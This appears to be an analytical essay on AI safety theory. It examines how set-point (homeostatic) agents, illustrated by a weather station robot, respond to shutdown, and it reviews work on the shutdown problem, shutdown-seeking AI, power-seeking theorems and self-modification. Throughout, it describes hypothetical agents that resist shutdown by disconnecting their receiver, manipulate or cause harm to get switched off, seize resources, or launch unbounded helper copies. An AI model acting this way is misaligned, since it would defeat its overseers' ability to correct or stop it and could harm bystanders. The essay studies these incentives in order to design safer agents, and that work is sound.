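Lowering the robot's upper limit from eight parts to four leaves it running, and it can work out how well it would do under either limit. If its owner presses the off switch instead, the robot gets no more readings from which to calculate a drive, so its designers have to decide how it values the time after it stops. They may do this without noticing, because reinforcement learning software usually stops adding up rewards when a run ends, which gives the time afterward a value of zero.

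An agent's goals affect whether people can shut it down only if it knows about its off switch and can interfere with it. Thornley (2024) contrasts such agents with MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, in *The shutdown problem*. MuZero doesn't know that people could switch it off and can't prevent it, so its goals make no difference. A thermostat is equally easy to switch off. The weather station robot is harder to switch off because it knows what its radio receiver is for and can disconnect it.

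### Three ways to count the time afterwards

Suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.9 and a crack in its casing that nobody can repair causes a deviation of 4. The deviation will remain 4 at every later step, whether or not the robot is running. For simplicity, let the drive equal the deviation.

A deviation-penalty agent that keeps running expects a total penalty of 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. If it counts nothing after shutdown, it prefers to be off, because a score of 0 is better than −40. Zero is also the best score it can get, so counting nothing scores the off state as if every set point were met exactly.

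A drive-reduction agent's drive never falls here, so it compares 0 with 0 and is indifferent.

The results change if the robot can correct the deviation in one step. The drive-reduction agent now gets a reward of 4 if it keeps running and nothing if it stops. The deviation-penalty agent is indifferent between running and stopping if it counts only deviations after this step, because there won't be any either way.

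The designers could also penalize a deviation-penalty agent for deviations in the world after it is switched off. If the robot is switched off before it repairs the crack, the casing stays cold, which the agent counts as a loss of 40. The table compares the agents and adds a case in which every variable stays at its set point as long as the robot is running.

| Situation | Deviation-penalty agent that counts nothing after shutdown | Drive-reduction agent | Deviation-penalty agent that goes on counting |
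|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation of 4 that nobody can cure | On −40, off 0: seeks shutdown | On 0, off 0: indifferent | On −40, off −40: indifferent |
| Deviation of 4 that the agent can cure in one step | On 0, off 0: indifferent | On 4, off 0: resists | On 0, off −40: resists |
| No deviation while the agent runs, but 4 at every step once it is off | On 0, off 0: indifferent | On 0, off 0: indifferent | On 0, off −40: resists |

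The set points are the same in all nine cases, so they can't by themselves determine whether an agent resists.

### Why the two rewards no longer agree

This doesn't contradict the equivalence of the two rewards that Keramati and Gutkin proved, because that result assumes that the agent either ends at its set points or runs indefinitely. If the agent can stop at step *k* with a drive of *D*ₖ, its total reward for reducing drive is

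*R* = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + … + γᵏ⁻²*D*ₖ₋₁) − γᵏ⁻¹*D*ₖ

The last term equals what the agent would lose if its drive stayed at *D*ₖ forever. A drive-reduction agent therefore chooses like a deviation-penalty agent that keeps counting its last deviation after it stops, whereas an ordinary deviation-penalty agent no longer counts it. The drive-reduction agent and the ordinary deviation-penalty agent make the same choices when neither can stop, but can choose differently when stopping is an option.

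Under the formula, an agent deciding whether to keep running compares its present drive with a weighted average of its future drives, because the weights on those future drives (0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on) add up to 1. It resists shutdown if the average is lower than its present drive and prefers shutdown if the average is higher. At its set points the drive is zero, and no average can be lower than that, so a drive-reduction agent whose needs are all met never has a reason to resist, however uncertain its future is.

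However, whether the robot gains or loses from being switched off can change within hours. Suppose its drive is 0 every evening and 4 every morning, after a night without sun, and it takes one reading at each of these times. It gains about 2.1 if it is switched off in the evening and loses about the same amount if it is switched off in the morning, so the evening is the better time for a technician to come and switch it off.

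The most that a drive-reduction agent can lose by stopping is its present drive. Designers could therefore deter it from disconnecting the receiver with a fixed penalty slightly larger than the highest drive it can reach, whatever its discount factor. For an agent that keeps counting deviations, the penalty might have to be 10 times the highest drive at γ = 0.9, and 100 times at γ = 0.99. But the drive-reduction agent will still accept large deviations to stay on. At γ = 0.9, it loses only 0.1 from an extra deviation of 1 lasting one step, so it would accept a one-step extra deviation of almost 40 to avoid losing 4.

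The effect of a temporary shutdown depends on how the software handles the restart. If it compares the first reading after the restart with the last one before the shutdown, the robot's reward includes any change in its drive while it was off. If the software starts afresh, the drive can rise from 0 to 4 while the robot is off without any punishment, and the robot then earns a reward of 4 by recharging, so it would have a reason to get itself switched off and on again as often as possible.

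### Rewards below zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, and prove that the agent values death exactly like a permanent state with zero reward. If the agent knows how its environment works and its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available.

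Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. But if the reward for being dead stays at zero, lowering all the other rewards by the same amount can turn an agent that protects itself into one that seeks death. A deviation-penalty agent that assigns zero reward after shutdown seeks death because its rewards are never above zero, unless it expects no deviations at all, in which case it is indifferent.

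Designers might try to fix this with a bonus for every step the robot keeps running, but no single bonus works in every situation the robot might be in. With a bonus of 4, a robot with a deviation of 4 that it can't correct is indifferent between stopping and continuing. If the deviation is 5, the robot gains 10 by stopping. If all its variables will stay at their set points, it loses 40 by stopping.

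Competing set points give the agent a stronger incentive to shut down, because some deviation always remains. The robot that alternated between two needs would accept as large a penalty to be switched off as to end the conflict. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes agents that seek shutdown immediately as fairly safe but not very useful. The robot would also be least reliable in a storm, when the people at the station most need it.

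Martin and colleagues found that AIXI becomes ever more confident that it will survive, even in a risky environment, because it learns only from histories in which it survived. A robot that has run for years without anyone pressing its off switch might similarly stop taking the switch into account. But AIXI can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

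### Staying operational as a set point

A designer could also give the robot the goal of staying on for its own sake. Suppose a variable is 1 when the robot is running and 0 when it is off, its set point is 1, and being off counts as a deviation of 4. An agent that counts nothing after shutdown never gets this penalty, because the deviation begins only at shutdown. A drive-reduction agent loses 4 if its software takes one last reading after the switch-off, and nothing if the last reading comes before it. An agent that goes on counting after shutdown loses 40. A set point for staying on therefore has an effect only if the agent counts at least one moment after it stops.

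In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed machines whose overriding goal would be to keep their own bodies in a viable state. These bodies would be soft and vulnerable, with sensors that detect damage. Man and Damasio argued that this design could give a machine something like feelings, a motive of its own, and more ability to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. They suggested that empathy with others could make such machines behave well.

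If "viable" means "running", then under this design shutdown is a deviation that the machine is built to prevent. Bostrom expected agents to pursue self-preservation as a means to other goals, but in this case it is a final goal, and it remains even when the machine's other needs are met. Empathy might outweigh this goal, but designers would have to build it in separately and make it strong enough.

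Designers could reduce a machine's resistance to shutdown by giving it set points for the condition of its body instead of its activity. A robot switched off in a dry shed is still intact. It would have a reason to resist a technician who planned to leave it out in the snow, but much less reason to resist one it trusted to store it properly.

### The shutdown problem

Researchers have studied these difficulties for agents with any kind of goal. Soares and colleagues introduced the shutdown problem in 2015. Thornley defines it as the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The robot that seeks shutdown in a storm and the robot that disconnects its receiver both fail the second requirement.

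Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, which gives the agent one utility function for normal operation and another for after someone presses the shutdown button. A correction makes the agent expect the same total utility whether or not someone presses it. For a deviation-penalty robot, being off would score −40 when the robot cannot repair the crack and 0 when it can. The robot would then be indifferent to shutdown in both cases, but it would also have no reason to keep its receiver working. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) add in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that it would be hard to train an agent to weigh its goals so precisely.

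Thornley proved three theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard. The first concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely, without affecting anything else. The agent doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself, and it meets some ordinary conditions, such as having consistent preferences and thinking at least one step ahead. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the future without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the future with one, however weak the preference. Limiting how much a set-point agent can lose therefore gives no protection when tampering has no other effects.

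The second theorem concerns how often an agent will have such a preference. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which means that if it doesn't prefer either of two options, it is exactly indifferent between them, and any slight improvement to one makes it prefer that one. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can have a short or a long life with anywhere from zero to five discoveries. It prefers more discoveries to fewer in a life of either length. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one.

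Agents with acceptable ranges can be indifferent between many more options. A robot that is certain to stay in range, and gives no weight to anything after shutdown, is indifferent between running for an hour and running for a year. But if it expects even a small chance of a storm that would push it out of range, running longer carries a larger expected penalty, so it prefers the shorter run. Designers could restore the indifference by widening the ranges, but the robot would then do less of the work they built it for.

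The third theorem covers cases where tampering has drawbacks. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to prevent or cause shutdown later. In Thornley's example, an agent gives up 50 discoveries at the first step to avoid being shut down at the second, when it can make 101. For a set-point agent, suppose that shutdown tomorrow would lead to a deviation of 4 at every step from then on, and that the agent goes on counting. To prevent this, it would accept a deviation today of up to:

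- 4 if its discount factor is 0.5;
- 36 if its discount factor is 0.9;
- 396 if its discount factor is 0.99.

Thornley considers making agents impatient a promising approach, but less patient agents are also less useful. A robot with a discount factor of 0.5 a day would do almost nothing in autumn to prepare for winter.

Designers could also train the agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that this had worked, because there are so many ways to tamper. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still persuade somebody else to block it, make threats or build a decoy button.

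*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the first theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog wants to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running until it is asked to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also consider it worse to ignore the request.

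This is a good objection for agents that care about people. But the robot aims only to keep its charge, temperature and spare parts within their ranges, so a request matters to it only as evidence about those three things. It has a reason to comply if a technician wants to switch it off because of a short circuit that would overheat its casing, but not if the technician wants to stop it from emptying the depot.

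### No preference about when to stop

Thornley suggests looking for a solution in agents with incomplete preferences. The idea is to train an agent to prefer better lives to worse ones of the same length, but to have no preference between lives of different lengths. Unlike ordinary indifference, this lack of preference remains however much either life is improved.

The robot from the earlier example can take a short road to the depot or a longer one through a valley without radio reception. Suppose its owner plans to switch it off tonight. The shutdown signal has a 90 percent chance of getting through on the short road and a 10 percent chance in the valley, and the valley road causes an extra deviation of 4 today. The robot compares the roads separately for each length of life. Whether it is switched off tonight or next week, the valley road is worse by 4, so the robot takes the short road,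 even though the valley would probably have kept it running longer. It behaves as if it couldn't influence when it is switched off.

This also removes the reason to seek shutdown. A robot that can't correct a deviation gains nothing by ending its life early, because it never ranks a short life above a long one. If designers define the end of a life as the moment the off signal arrives, the robot will still try not to fall into a ravine, since lying broken at the bottom would make its life worse without making it shorter.

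*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a 2026 experiment on this idea by Cullen, Thornley and colleagues. They trained agents in small grids where the agents could collect coins and press a button to delay the end of the game. The reward encouraged the agents to vary the length of their games. The agents learned to choose each length almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each length.

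Thorstad thinks an agent without a preference about how long a game lasts gives up too much performance. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Such an agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

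The example is less damaging for a robot at work, because nearly every action leaves some chance of each length of life. The robot therefore compares its options length by length, as it did with the two roads, instead of choosing at random. It can still invest in the future, for example by fetching a solar panel, which makes a short life slightly worse and a long life better. Designers can set how much each counts.

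But the danger raised by the comparison with the tax-dodger is real. The robot would take the battery from the emergency transmitter in the mountain hut even if its owner was certain to switch it off that evening for doing so, because it ignores how its actions affect when it is switched off. The owner could then retrain it, which is better than facing a robot that fights back, but the hut would have been without a working transmitter in the meantime.

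### Machines that want to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson propose making shutdown an AI's only final goal. The AI would do useful work because its designers would put obstacles between it and the off switch, and remove them once it had completed its tasks. For example, they could lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the AI secretly learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, and the designers would find out that it had become dangerous.

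An AI whose goal is to shut down also has less reason to keep checking whether it has succeeded. An agent that has made its 32 paperclips can always count them again, but it can't check anything after shutting down. Before then, it can hardly be mistaken about whether it has succeeded, because it hasn't succeeded if it is still running.

A deviation-penalty agent that counts no deviations after shutdown is an accidental version of a shutdown-seeking AI. It prefers to be shut down whenever it expects a deviation, and its designers could use this preference by keeping the off switch out of its reach until it has finished its work. Goldstein and Robinson mention negative rewards as a possible way to build a shutdown-seeking AI.

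Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that an agent with the goal of being shut down will manipulate people into switching it off. An AI meant to draw cute animals might draw disturbing ones until its users switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is safe, since the AI ends up off and its designers can try again. The designers could also respond to misbehavior with a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI too little computing power to do further harm but doesn't immediately fulfill its goal of being shut down.

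This reply is convincing for disturbing pictures, but not if the quickest way to get switched off is to cause serious harm once. The robot might smash the emergency transmitter because that would bring its owner running. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge other risks, including an AI that counts all its copies as itself and tries to destroy the world so that none of them is left running. They also concede that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to change its goal. It would let people switch it off without being corrigible in the wider sense.

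### Is a homeostatic agent naturally interruptible?

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas lists "natural corrigibility and interruptibility" among the benefits of homeostatic goals.

The claim is right for a drive-reduction agent whose needs are all met. It is also right for an agent that counts nothing after shutdown, since that agent never resists. But Pihlakas's formula penalizes deviations from the set points, so under it an agent that counts nothing after shutdown tries to get switched off whenever it expects penalties. If the penalties continue after shutdown, even a fully satisfied agent resists, provided it would keep its variables closer to their set points than they would be without it. Bounded needs limit how much the agent can gain or lose from shutdown, but whether it expects a gain or a loss depends on how it counts the time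 afterwards.

The claim is also weakest when something has gone wrong, which is when people are most likely to interrupt a machine. The machine's readings are often out of range at that point, so a drive-reduction agent would forgo the most drive reduction by stopping.

Pihlakas would also give the agent a goal of being agreeable, which could act as a partial off switch while still allowing honest counterarguments. But this goal has to outweigh the agent's other goals. If disobeying a shutdown order has a penalty of 30 and shutdown would lose the agent 40, it will disobey.

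Pihlakas mentions as an open problem that a system may become too important to shut down, and suggests slowing it down gradually instead. This reduces resistance to each step. If switching the robot off would cause a loss of 40, reducing its power by a tenth might cause a loss of only 4, and a penalty of 5 for interfering would make it comply. But if the robot foresees nine more reductions and could prevent them all by disconnecting its receiver now, it stands to lose the full 40 by complying.

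## What the power-seeking theorems say about set-point goals

Whether the weather station robot lets a technician switch it off depends partly on how its designers score the time after shutdown. The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results that are meant to avoid relying on such details. They describe what an agent would do under most of the goals it could have. Some of them cover satisficers as well as maximizers, so they seem to cast doubt on the idea that modest goals make an agent safe.

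### Counting goals

Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a cherry. The right door leads to an apple and a banana, and the robot may take one of them. There are six possible goals, one for each way to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three fruits. A maximizer takes the best fruit, while a satisficer picks at random among the fruits worth at least 3.

| Cherry | Apple | Banana | Maximizer's door | Chance that the satisficer goes right |
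|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right | 100% |

The maximizer goes right under four of the six goals. The satisficer always goes right under two and is indifferent between the doors under the other four, so it never favors the left door.

The maximizer's result comes from swapping the fruits' values. When the cherry is the best fruit, the robot goes through the left door. Swapping the cherry's value with either the apple's or the banana's gives a goal that makes the robot go right, so each goal that makes it go left has two counterparts that make it go right. Reassigning the same values to different outcomes like this is called a relabeling.

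In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) applied this argument to agents that move between a finite number of states and always act optimally. They compare two actions under every relabeling of a goal. Roughly, if the first action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the second's, the first is better under at least as many relabelings as it is worse. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there can do, averaged over many goals. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with one option has a power of 1/2, and a state with two has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

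These models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up in the long run, and it could stay forever in the off state or any of five others. The off state is then best in only one of every six ways of assigning the agent's preferences to those states. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. But a deviation-penalty agent that counts nothing after shutdown always gives the off state the best possible score, so its designers, perhaps unintentionally, have chosen one of the minority of goals that favor shutdown.

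*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result in two ways. First, if the larger set of options contains *n* copies of the smaller one, at least *n* times as many relabelings favor the larger set as favor the smaller. Second, the result holds for every way of choosing that depends only on the options' expected utilities, not just maximizing but also satisficing and even picking the worst option.

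All these agents can be redirected by changing their goals, a property Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. The two researchers expect better training methods to produce it more often. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an algorithm that can't find its way out of the first room will stay there whatever its designers reward. One that explores well will stay if the key in the first room is worth more than a sword further on, and leave if the sword is worth more.

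### Relabeling a set point

The argument works only if the agent could have had the relabeled goal. That assumption is reasonable for fruit, since a robot that prefers apples is as plausible as one that prefers cherries. Set points are different because the levels of a variable are ordered.

Suppose a robot's battery has five levels, from 0 to 4, and the robot has a target of 2 with squared penalties. The levels then score −4, −1, 0, −1 and −4. Because two of the scores appear twice, there are 5!/(2! × 2!) = 30 distinct ways to assign them to the levels. Only the original assignment still has set-point form. Another assignment, −1, −4, 0, −4 and −1, penalizes the robot more for being slightly off its target than for being far off it. Even if we require only that the penalty never shrinks as the battery moves away from its best level, just 9 of the 30 qualify.

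Suppose that staying home keeps the battery at level 2, while a trip to the depot lets the robot choose any of the other four levels. The depot offers four times as many options, and 24 of the 30 relabelings favor going there. The robot with the actual set point stays home. The theorem holds for the relabelings, but 29 of them describe machines that no longer have a set point. The result for satisficers therefore doesn't show that set-point agents seek power, although it doesn't show that they are harmless either.

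Turning the scale upside down is a relabeling that always preserves set points. On a scale from 0 to 4, a target of 1 becomes 3 and a target of 0 becomes 4. If the robot can reach only levels 0 and 1 with its current resources, the argument still works for set points, because each target it can reach has a mirror image that it would need more resources to reach. If the robot can already reach levels 0 to 3, the argument fails, because a target of 1 and its mirror image of 3 are both within reach.

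### How often a target is out of reach

For set points, it is simpler to ask how likely a target is to lie beyond the agent's reach. Suppose an agent can reach 30 percent of the possible target values without more resources, and each target is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. With one drive, the agent has a 70 percent chance of wanting more resources. With five independent drives, the chance that all five targets are within reach is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent, so the agent has about a 99.8 percent chance of wanting more resources.

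| Share of target values within reach | One drive wants more | At least one of two | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Adding drives can therefore strengthen the incentive to acquire resources, because each one is another need that could go unmet. The figures depend on the drives being independent. If all five targets rose and fell together, the chance in the first row would stay at 70 percent.

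An agent with set points may want more resources, but only up to a limit. Suppose each drive's target is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 100, and the agent can reach only 30. A target beyond its reach is then 35 units too far away on average, and never more than 70. If a single resource extends the reach of every drive, the agent needs enough of it to reach its highest target. That target averages 50 with one drive and 83 with five, so extra drives make the agent want more on average, but never more than 100.

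Some shortages are also too small to be worth correcting. With squared penalties, if a trip to the depot has a penalty of 225, it is worthwhile only when the target is more than 15 units out of reach. For an agent with one drive, this lowers the chance of a trip from 70 to 55 percent. With five drives, the chance that at least one of them justifies the trip by itself is still 98 percent.

The weakest assumption is that targets are spread evenly, because designers choose them. The robot's designers know roughly how much charge one solar panel provides. If they set every target within the robot's reach, no drive will need more reach to meet its target, however many drives there are. The robot could still seek more reach as insurance, or because correcting one variable disturbs another.

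### Options that help whatever the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares an agent's situations by the lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the simplest comparison, the agent keeps every lottery it had and gains some new ones. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't do worse with the larger set, whatever its goal, and an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose it. A set-point agent whose target is certain to be met either way is indifferent between the two sets.

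A stronger result covers resources that widen the agent's options in every direction. Suppose the robot can now set the probability that its battery stays in range all winter anywhere from 5 to 95 percent, and a second panel would widen this to between 1 and 99 percent. Tarsney proves that every agent that cares at all about which outcome it gets will strictly prefer the wider options. The proof doesn't depend on relabeling, so it applies to set-point agents too. The robot would try to get the panel even if failing to get it meant the battery was certain to leave its range, as long as the chance of failing was below about 4 percent, since 0.96 × 0.99 is about 0.95.

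An agent that is already certain to stay in range is again the exception, because no lottery is better for it than certainty.

Tarsney treats survival as keeping every option, because an agent that survives could still do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. This holds for an agent that cares only about the state of the world, but not for one that counts nothing after shutdown. If its casing were cracked, that agent would still incur penalties while idle, but it would incur none after shutdown.

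Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that when they do, no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose a robot's battery will end up at one of ten levels. One device lets the robot rule out any single level and makes the other nine equally likely. A second device lets it raise the chance of one level to 25 percent and leaves the others at about 8 percent each.

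A robot with an acceptable range of nine levels should take the first device, which guarantees that it stays in range. A robot that accepts only one level should take the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance of reaching that level, compared with 11 percent for the first. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please". An agent with wide ranges is easy to please, so it mostly tries to avoid a few bad outcomes.

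The results are more predictive for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most agents to find this tempting, unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require a large sacrifice. The first exception will often apply to set-point agents. If the robot already has a 99 percent chance of staying in range, controlling the whole world could raise that chance by only one percentage point. The exception no longer applies after a severe shortage, because the agent's prospects are then much worse.

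One agent can also gain power without reducing anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so accommodating that they would accept any suggestion from one another, so each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power only when they want different outcomes and won't give way, as when the robot and a mountain hut both need the same battery.

### From useful to pursued

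Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue many ends, but the wealth isn't worth the time needed to acquire it. To find out what agents would choose, Gallow draws their desires at random. In a single decision between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are.

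Gallow finds that an agent making several decisions in a row leans toward keeping its present desires, having more choices later, and leaving less to chance. None of these is a general leaning toward survival or resources. For example, an agent might have to choose between taking a safe option and stopping, or playing Russian roulette and facing the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a randomly motivated agent that sticks to its plans is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

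Even odds between any two plans don't rule out a bias toward one kind of plan. Suppose the robot has ten plans for the winter, and nine of them begin with fetching a solar panel. If every plan is equally likely to be the best, any two are evenly matched, but there is a nine in ten chance that the best plan begins with the panel. Gallow accepts that having more plans of one kind creates a bias toward that kind. But plans with more choices in them also tend to be less predictable, which creates a bias the other way, and Gallow has "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a complicated case.

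Gallow's random desires also don't resemble set points. Gallow assumes that, before we know an agent's goal, we have no reason to expect one outcome to suit it better than another. For set points this is false even if every target is equally likely. On the battery with levels 0 to 4, the average squared penalty over all five targets is 6 at either end but only 2 in the middle. Agents with random set points therefore tend to favor moderate amounts. Theorems that treat all outcomes alike can't show this advantage of set-point goals.

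An agent that seeks power may still stop well short of disempowering humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such agents to nation-states. A state that seeks power needn't destroy all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. This reason doesn't apply to the robot, because its three ranges don't include any concern for people.

### Who chooses the goal

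Thorstad's thought experiment shows how fragile the counting is. Designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most relabelings favor entering it, so the counting implies that designers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. One could reply that a clever agent would see that these states are all much the same, but that reply abandons counting states.

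For a set-point agent, the second answer is right. The robot can arrange six spare parts on its shelf in 720 orders, but its reward is the same for all of them because it depends only on charge, temperature and the number of parts. An action that opens up thousands of new possibilities may therefore do nothing to increase the reward the robot can get.

Thorstad also argues that facts about relabelings are little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. Someone who would help an old lady across the street would rob her if their values were reversed, but it isn't just luck that they don't have the reversed values. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so at most they show that designers need to use some judgment. Turner and colleagues had already conceded that some relabelings are likelier than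 others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they warned that a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Turner went further in a note added in 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an essay on the early results, calling the essay technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

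Designers sometimes mistype a set point or use the wrong unit, but their mistakes rarely look like random relabelings. If the robot's software read its casing range of 10 to 40 degrees as Fahrenheit, the robot would try to keep its casing between about −12 and 4 degrees Celsius, and on a mild day it would need refrigeration to do so. The mistaken goal is still a set-point goal, but its target is now out of reach. The count of unreachable targets is therefore a better guide to such errors than the count of relabelings.

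Training can cause a different kind of error, in which the agent doesn't learn the goal that its designers rewarded. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but learned to value the keys themselves, so it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. A robot trained only when parts were scarce might similarly learn to collect parts without limit, rather than to keep between four and eight. Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems, and that training in a wider range of situations makes these errors less likely. For the robot, that would mean often training it with a full shelf.

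## Helpers, successors and self-modification

Even if training teaches the weather station robot to keep between four and eight parts on its shelf, the robot could still launch another machine that has no such limits. AI agents already create helpers routinely. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes several systems in which a main agent splits a long task and sends the pieces to subagents. An agent with modest goals may therefore be no safer than the agents it creates, including later versions of itself.

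### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer that can rewrite its own code has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. If *U* is the agent's utility and E is an expected value, the argument rests on this inequality:

E(*U*, if an agent that maximizes *U* exists) ≥ E(*U*, if an agent that satisfices *U* exists)

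A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Putting a maximizer in charge therefore can't lower expected utility, unless others punish agents for being maximizers. A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its threshold could instead turn itself into a maximizer with one simple change and leave the planning to the maximizer. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely as maximizers to be dangerous.

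The word "want" in the title is usually too strong. Becoming a maximizer is one of several acceptable plans, so the inequality shows only that a satisficer has no objection to it. A comment below the essay describes a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to become one. Sally is on a game show, and her threshold is an expected nine paperclips. She tosses a coin, and if she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she first rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will hold out for ten and can expect nine.

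An agent with a set point of nine paperclips would not rewrite itself to maximize paperclips. With squared penalties, accepting the nine gives an expected penalty of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and holding out for ten gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Sally's threshold applies to an average, so a surplus when she wins makes up for a shortage when she loses. A set point penalizes both, which gives a set-point agent a reason not to become a maximizer.

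Having several thresholds offers less protection than having upper limits. A commenter suggested that maximizing one thing could ruin an agent's chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong replied that several thresholds reduce to one, because the agent can require only that its smallest surplus over any threshold be above zero on average. By the original argument, the agent could then meet this single threshold by creating a helper that makes the smallest surplus as large as possible. The helper would keep trying to increase that surplus even after all of the agent's needs were met.

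### The tireless copy

A set-point agent tries to minimize its total penalty, so it has no use for a helper with a different goal, but it might well want a helper that pursues the same goal harder. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the comments on Pihlakas's essay about homeostatic goals, in the exchange about the AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin.

Byrnes's AI finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant, so it won't build a fortress around the bin to be a little more certain. But it can rent a server, copy its own code onto it and disable the part that makes it lazy. The copy works tirelessly to raise the probability of success from 99.99 percent to 99.9999 percent. Byrnes compares this to a person in debt who decides to take Adderall because they can't concentrate well enough to hold down a desk job.

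The robot that stored units in case its supply failed shows how much an agent could gain this way. When each stored unit added a penalty of 1, it stored six and had an expected loss of about 7.6, of which 6 came from storing the units and 1.6 from the risk of running out. The table shows what happens if a helper does the storing and the robot doesn't count the helper's effort.

| Who stores the units | Units stored | Robot's expected loss |
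|---|---|---|
| The robot | 6 | 7.6 |
| A helper that stops at 6 | 6 | 1.6 |
| A helper that stops at 16 | 16 | 0.0015 |
| A helper without a limit | No limit | Approaches zero |

The robot benefits from launching a helper without a limit if doing so adds a penalty of less than about 7.6. But it gains almost as much from a helper that stops at 16 units. It has no reason to include a limit unless its designers penalize leaving it out, and a penalty of just 0.01 would be enough.

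The robot would have less reason to make itself tireless than to make a tireless copy. Suppose a fortress takes 500 hours to build and each hour of work has a penalty of 1. If the robot removes its own laziness, it will still do the 500 hours of work, for a penalty of 500 under its present goals. If a copy does the work, those goals penalize the hours only if they cover effort by any machine.

### Pihlakas's replies

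Pihlakas agreed that an agent might create a helper like this, and described homeostatic goals as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Pihlakas also pointed out that a helper would take some resources. But the robot launches it only once and benefits for as long as it works. With a discount factor of 0.99, a helper that reduces the robot's penalty by only 0.1 per step reduces the total discounted penalty by 10. The robot would have more reason not to launch the helper if it had to charge from the robot's battery, but a helper with its own solar panel wouldn't need to.

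Pihlakas also argued that an agent with several needs might consider how a helper would affect those needs before launching it. For example, if the helper's walls would block the robot's air vent and make its casing too warm, the robot would take this into account. But the robot has no such reason to consider the emergency transmitter in the mountain hut.

Delegation also removes some of the conflicts between needs that would otherwise restrain the robot. These conflicts arise partly because an agent with several set points has only one body to meet them all. If a helper makes the trip to the depot, for example, the robot's battery stays charged. Byrnes had made a similar point about time, noting that the AI can eat lunch while its helper builds the fortress.

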